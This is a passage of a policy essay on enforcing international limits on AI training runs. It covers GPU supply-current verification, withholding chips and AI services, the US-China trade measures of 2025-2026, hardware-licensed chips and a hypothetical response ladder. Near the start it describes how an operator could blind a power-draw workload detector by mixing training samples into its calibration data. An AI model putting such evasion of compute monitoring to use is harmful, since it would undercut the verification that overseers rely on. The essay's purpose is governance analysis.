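In another experiment, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power cable of a single H200 chip (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). A program learned what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore most of them by acting only when many chips triggered alarms together, since a large training run needs many chips.

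The method is vulnerable while inspectors record permitted work, because they must do so on the operator's own chips and the operator can run some training at the same time. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples that the program used to set its alarm threshold. Those 90 seconds completely hid one kind of concealed training, and the program gave no sign of a problem.

This is especially awkward for a deployment response, because the responder would be running new kinds of work. To avoid constant alarms, inspectors would have to make new recordings just after a breach, when the two governments trusted each other least. Inspectors could reduce the problem by recording a wide range of permitted work while relations were still good, including work that would be allowed only during a response.

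When the response ends, the violator must also be able to check that the responder has cut back. This is easiest if the limit is on the number of chips, because inspectors can count the ones switched off. A limit on how chips are used, such as a cap on automated research, would be much harder to check, since the same model can write ordinary software and research code on the same chips.

Responding through deployment is better than responding through training, but it is a weak response. A government can withdraw it if the government runs its models on its own servers, keeps them away from the violator and sets an end date in advance. The response can make up for a forbidden model where running more copies or making more attempts works about as well as having a better model. It would do little against a violator whose model could do something that no permitted model can. It best suits a small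 or doubtful breach, because after a false alarm the responder would have gained some months of extra AI use and perhaps slightly faster research, but would not have trained a forbidden model.

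## What can be withheld from a violator and later restored?

A government could respond to a breach by denying the violator chip deliveries, foreign AI services, customers abroad or freedom from close inspection, instead of training a matching model or using its permitted models more. Because nobody trains a new model, responding this way to a false alarm would disrupt trade and waste time but add no extra capability.

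Governments used several measures of this kind in 2025 and 2026, but no one had broken a limit on AI training in any of these cases. They show how quickly a government can impose and lift such measures, but not whether the measures would make a violator comply with a limit again.

### Six weeks of retaliation

On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any subsidiary in which they held at least a 50% stake. This "Affiliates Rule" could have affected tens of thousands of companies, and China promised "necessary measures" in response, as Liu (2025) reported in *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure*. On 9 October China announced new export controls on rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and by 10 November each government had suspended its measure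 in exchange for the other's, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026).

This is close to tit-for-tat working as intended. Each government withheld something the other needed, and both backed down within about six weeks. But neither had gained anything in the meantime that it could not give back, so this case is much easier than one involving a forbidden training run.

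The truce paired other measures in the same way. Mondaq's *United States And China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal* (2025) describes how both countries suspended port fees on each other's ships. Both also suspended tariffs of 24 per cent but kept a 10 per cent tariff, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026).

The two governments suspended most of these measures rather than repealing them. The suspension was to last until 10 November 2026, and in September they extended it to 10 January 2027. Washington had considered an extension of three to six months and Beijing had wanted a longer one, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*. Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, said that China could accept a two-month extension because the United States could not end its dependence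 on Chinese rare earths in that time.

Under such a truce, the restrictions return if the governments do nothing. A response to a suspected AI breach would need the opposite default, ending on a fixed date unless the responder renews it. A response to a false alarm would then end even if officials were too embarrassed to admit the mistake.

Domestic law can also end a response early. The US Supreme Court overturned Trump's emergency tariffs in 2026, and his government had to prepare replacements under another law. In an arms-control dispute, a ruling like that could cancel a response while the violator was still over the limit.

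### Cutting off an AI service

A government can cut off an AI service within hours. On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners without an export licence from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026).

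Two weeks later the government allowed about 100 American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Officials had imposed the order after Amazon and other companies warned that users could get around the models' safeguards. They lifted it once Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

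Anthropic could meet that condition within days, which helps explain why the order lasted only 18 days. The order was also blunter than the government presumably intended, because a restriction on foreigners cut off Americans too. A government that planned to use this measure against a violator would want companies to be able to separate customers by country beforehand. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public, but only a vetted group of American organisations got Mythos 5, which fell short of the access planned for launch day.

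Withholding access to American models would probably be a weak measure against China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially offer their models in mainland China, and Chinese companies have good models of their own. Tighter controls would mainly make it harder for Chinese developers to train on the answers of American models.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Chips are more promising to withhold because China still gets many of its best ones from abroad. Washington had already restricted sales to China, so Chinese companies rented the same chips in foreign data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments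 to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, with an exemption for American companies.

The threshold equals the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In 12 weeks at half speed, they could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The threshold applies to one data centre or several linked ones, so a company could still rent less than the threshold at each of several unconnected sites.

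The rule took effect on 19 November, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Officials judge each application separately, so they could loosen or tighten the restriction as relations change without writing a new rule.

China's Commerce Ministry said that the rule violated understandings between Trump and Xi, and it threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Existing data centres won't need their licences until after that date, so Beijing can reconsider before the rule has its full effect.

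China therefore did not immediately carry out its threat, though it easily could have. It may have valued the truce more than retaliation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. Retaliation would have put the rest of that bargain at risk.

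The rule also shows a difficulty with using chips to enforce an agreement, because a government can withhold only what it still supplies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Washington could have threatened to cut off this supply in response to a breach. If it cuts off the supply before any breach, it can no longer use that threat to deter one.

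An agreement that relied on this threat would therefore have to restore some of the supply first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would work roughly like this. Members would promise not to use the most advanced chips for excessively risky training runs, and non-members would have limited access to those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a shared list of restricted countries, so that a sale to any of them would in effect need an international licence. It warns that this arrangement is hard to protect against a member that later leaves.

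### What stays lost after access returns

Lifting a restriction doesn't give back the time lost under it. If research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.4, as in the earlier invented example, a country that lost a tenth of its research chips for a month because of a false alarm would fall about a day behind. That harm is small compared with that of training a forbidden model in error. But after a real breach, the lost time is what makes the restriction useful, because it is a lasting loss that can be set against a lasting gain.

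A restriction also encourages the other side to find substitutes. The day after the November rule, shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 per cent because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips. Shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by almost 7 per cent. One day's share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may not match how many chips Chinese factories will make. China had already spent about a decade building up its chip industry, so it is hard to say how much the rule will add to that effort.

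China's own ban had a similar effect on the United States. In December 2024, China stopped selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers in response to restrictions on chips. The ban caused shortages, and some companies redirected shipments through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). American officials have since urged other large economies to rely less on Chinese minerals, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes. China suspended the ban after 11 months, but sellers still need licences and still cannot sell to American military users.

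Companies also prepare for a suspended measure to return. Lawyers writing for Mondaq advised exporters to get ready for the Affiliates Rule even though its suspension had just been extended. A chip factory takes years to build and pay for itself, so its owners care more about whether there will be another restriction than about how long the last one lasted. This suggests that even a short suspension of chip sales could encourage a good deal of domestic investment if it convinced Chinese buyers that supplies were unreliable.

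Third countries also suffer losses. Two Malaysian companies that work on data centres, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each lost nearly 20 per cent of their share value on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*. The governments of such countries would have reason to press for an early end to any similar response, whether or not the violator had complied.

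Closer inspection has fewer lasting effects on trade, but the information it reveals cannot be taken back. If inspectors spend a month in a data centre and find no violation, they will still have learned something about its equipment and working methods.

### Chips that need permission to keep working

A seller who stops delivering chips has no control over those already delivered. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips that would need regular permission to keep working. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a security processor, which could report what the chip had computed or block certain kinds of work.

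One of the processor's functions would be to check an operating licence, a message that an authority signs with a secret digital key. The processor can recognise a valid signature but cannot forge one. When the licence expires, the chip stops unless it has received a new licence. The authority does not need to seize the chip or even know where it is, so expiry would also disable chips that a government claimed to have lost.

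Withholding operating licences stops a violator's run sooner if each licence is short. Aarne and Petrie give the example of chip software whose versions might remain valid for three months, or one month for early versions. If operating licences also lasted three months, a violator that began a 12-week run just after a renewal would finish before it needed another. It would need at least two renewals during the run with one-month licences, and 11 with weekly ones. But shorter licences also create more chances for a political quarrel to shut down ordinary work.

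Only parts of this system exist. Some chips contain security modules, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for them. Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial designs would satisfy rival states, because manufacturers hurry to release new chips and few buyers can judge the chips' security. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include licensing in a proposed "pause button" for large training runs, but accept that mechanisms requiring hardware changes are generally not ready for use.

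Each side would also need to be sure that the other had not built in a secret way around the lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own security processor, with both in every device, and that the device should lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, and a factory had tampered with 1,000 devices, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one.

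None of this would affect the roughly 20 million AI chips that already exist, unless their owners agreed to refit them. A country could also make new chips without the lock. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually enough for others to react, but China has its own chip industry and would have a strong motive to expand it if a rival could switch off its imported chips.

### Who would hold the keys?

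If a chip needed a licence signed by both the United States and China, either government could stop it by not signing. If one signature were enough, a violator could sign its own licences. So with only two countries, any licence that lets one country respond to the other's breach also lets it abuse the system.

Aarne and Petrie discuss the joint arrangement as a mutual veto, which they expect governments to use rarely, mainly as leverage to make a leading country slow down or share its technology. They call it a "less explosive" version of MAIM, the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. Unlike a bombed data centre, a locked chip works again when the next licence arrives.

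The violator could retaliate by refusing to renew the responder's licences. Both countries would then lose computing power, and the one whose economy depended more on AI would suffer more. If that was the responder, it might not dare to use its veto. A government could also find a way around the locks on its own chips and then refuse to renew its rival's licences, which would reduce its rival's computing power but not its own.

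To limit this danger, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring joint approval only for chips used in AI research and development. Chips that run hospitals or banking systems could fall back on permanent basic rules that let approved models keep running. They admit that this would be technically very difficult in early versions. Another option is to let a majority of key-holders extend the current rules when they cannot agree on new ones, but with three key-holders, two could still combine against the third.

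Locks may even make cheating more tempting. Aarne and Petrie model a race in which winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, and racing carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. The country that cheats first gains if its chance of winning exceeds 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 per cent. If winning is worth twice the existing balance, the threshold drops to 56 per cent. Under inspections alone, a rival that detects a breach can start racing immediately, which lowers the cheat's chance of winning. With locks, a cheat can break its own and pull ahead while its rival is still trying to unlock its chips.

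That argument applies most strongly to locks that block whole categories of work under rules that nobody can change alone. If one government instead withholds a licence for a fixed period, its own chips keep running unless the violator retaliates. All of this is still only a design. Finke's favourable case is one in which countries hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, but Finke assumes for planning purposes that they will not.

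### A ladder for a run at three times the limit

Suppose that an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations and one country completes a run of 3 × 10²⁵. The run would need about 8,300 H100 chips working at half speed for 12 weeks, in a site small enough that satellites might miss it. The table sets out an illustrative series of responses, which does not come from any treaty or published draft.

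| Step | Trigger | Duration | Condition for lifting | If the violator keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extra inspections | Credible signs of an undeclared run | 30 days, renewable once | Inspectors account for the chips at the site | Inspectors keep visiting the site for a year |
| 2. No new chip deliveries | Inspectors find a run over the limit, or cannot get in | 90 days, renewable | The run has stopped and inspectors can monitor the chips | Deliveries resume, but only to monitored sites |
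| 3. No rented chips or AI services from abroad | Firm evidence that the run finished at three times the limit | Six months, renewable once | The violator hands over the run's records and opens its large sites to monitoring | Rental resumes for declared work only |
| 4. No licences for half of the violator's research chips | The violator refuses those terms or starts another forbidden run | Until a year after the forbidden run ended | The year is over and inspectors know of no other forbidden run | The violator gives its rival access to the model, or the parties negotiate a new limit |

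Each measure ends on its set date unless the responder renews it. The early steps need only modest evidence because mistakes there do little harm. If the signs in step 1 came from a harmless project, its owner will only have undergone a month or two of inspections. Stopping deliveries for 90 days does more harm, so that step requires direct evidence or a refusal to allow inspections.

None of the conditions requires the violator to prove that it has deleted the model, since nobody knows how to prove that. A condition the violator cannot meet would keep the restriction in force forever and remove the violator's reason to comply. Finke notes that the conditions for relaxing a limit on AI that most accurately reflect the danger are often the hardest to verify, while a fixed date is easy to verify but does not show whether the danger has passed. The ladder mostly relies on dates and on things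 that inspectors can see.

Step 4 lasts a year because training methods are estimated to become three times as efficient annually. After about a year, the law-abiding rival could therefore match the forbidden run without exceeding the limit. If the violator had also returned to the limit, its gain from the model itself would then be gone. If efficiency improves by a factor of only 1.5 a year, catching up would take about two years and eight months, so the step would have to last much longer.

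Step 4 also depends on hardware that nobody has built. Without it, the responder could raise tariffs or close its market, which would cost the violator money but might not slow its research. Every step would be different if China were responding to an American breach, because China supplies few of America's AI chips. It could withhold minerals. According to American government estimates quoted by The Straits Times, China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 36 per cent of its mined antimony. Withholding these minerals would harm American manufacturers but affect AI research only slowly.

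The fallback in the last row, access to the forbidden model, would let the rival share the gain without training a second one. Aarne and Petrie discuss this kind of sharing as a way to preserve a balance of power, possibly at a market price. On their proposed chips, the rival could run the model privately but could not copy its weights. With ordinary chips, the model would have to stay on the violator's servers, where the violator could read the rival's questions. Either way, the rival would have to trust a model made by a government that had just cheated and might have trained the model to give worse answers to some users.

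### Does any of this offset the gain?

No step in the ladder removes the forbidden model from the world. What withholding can reduce is the violator's lead.

Suppose the forbidden model speeds up the violator's research by a third, as in earlier examples, and the rival takes a year to catch up. In that year, the violator gains four extra months of research progress. Withholding chips reduces that gain, and the reduction is larger the more research depends on chips. The table shows two invented cases, in which research speed is proportional to compute to the power of 0.4 or 0.8.

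| Share of research chips withheld for a year | Violator's extra progress, power of 0.4 | Violator's extra progress, power of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| A tenth | 3.3 months | 2.7 months |
| A third | 1.6 months | −0.4 months |
| Half | 0.1 months | −2.8 months |

To cancel the lead, the responder must withhold about half of the violator's research chips for the whole year with the weaker dependence on chips, or a little under a third with the stronger one. So withholding works best when a shortage of chips limits AI research, which is also when a secret lead should compound most slowly.

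Both columns probably overstate how well the measure works. A country that lost a third of its chips could take the whole loss from consumer services and leave its researchers with as many chips as before. To prevent this, the responder would have to withhold research chips specifically. Only the proposed licences could do that, and the two governments would first have to agree on which chips those were. The table also assumes that restrictions begin as soon as the run ends. If detection and confirmation took six months, the violator would already have gained two months, and the responder would have to withhold more to offset them.

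A response can make a breach unprofitable without cancelling the lead. In the earlier game, a response that took 2 points from the violator in each of five rounds outweighed a lasting edge of half a point a round. Withholding chips or markets could plausibly hurt a violator that much. But the responder also loses sales and invites retaliation, and the November episode shows that a government may decide not to accept those consequences.

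The threat is also likely to weaken each time a government uses it. Suppose foreign suppliers provide a third of a country's research chips when it first breaks the limit. After a year without them, it invests in its own factories, and by its next breach foreign suppliers provide only a tenth. In the left-hand column of the table, a year of withholding could then cut the violator's extra progress from 4 months to no lower than 3.3, whereas the first response cut it to 1.6. A longer second response would not help much, since the country would no longer need most of the chips its rival was refusing to sell.
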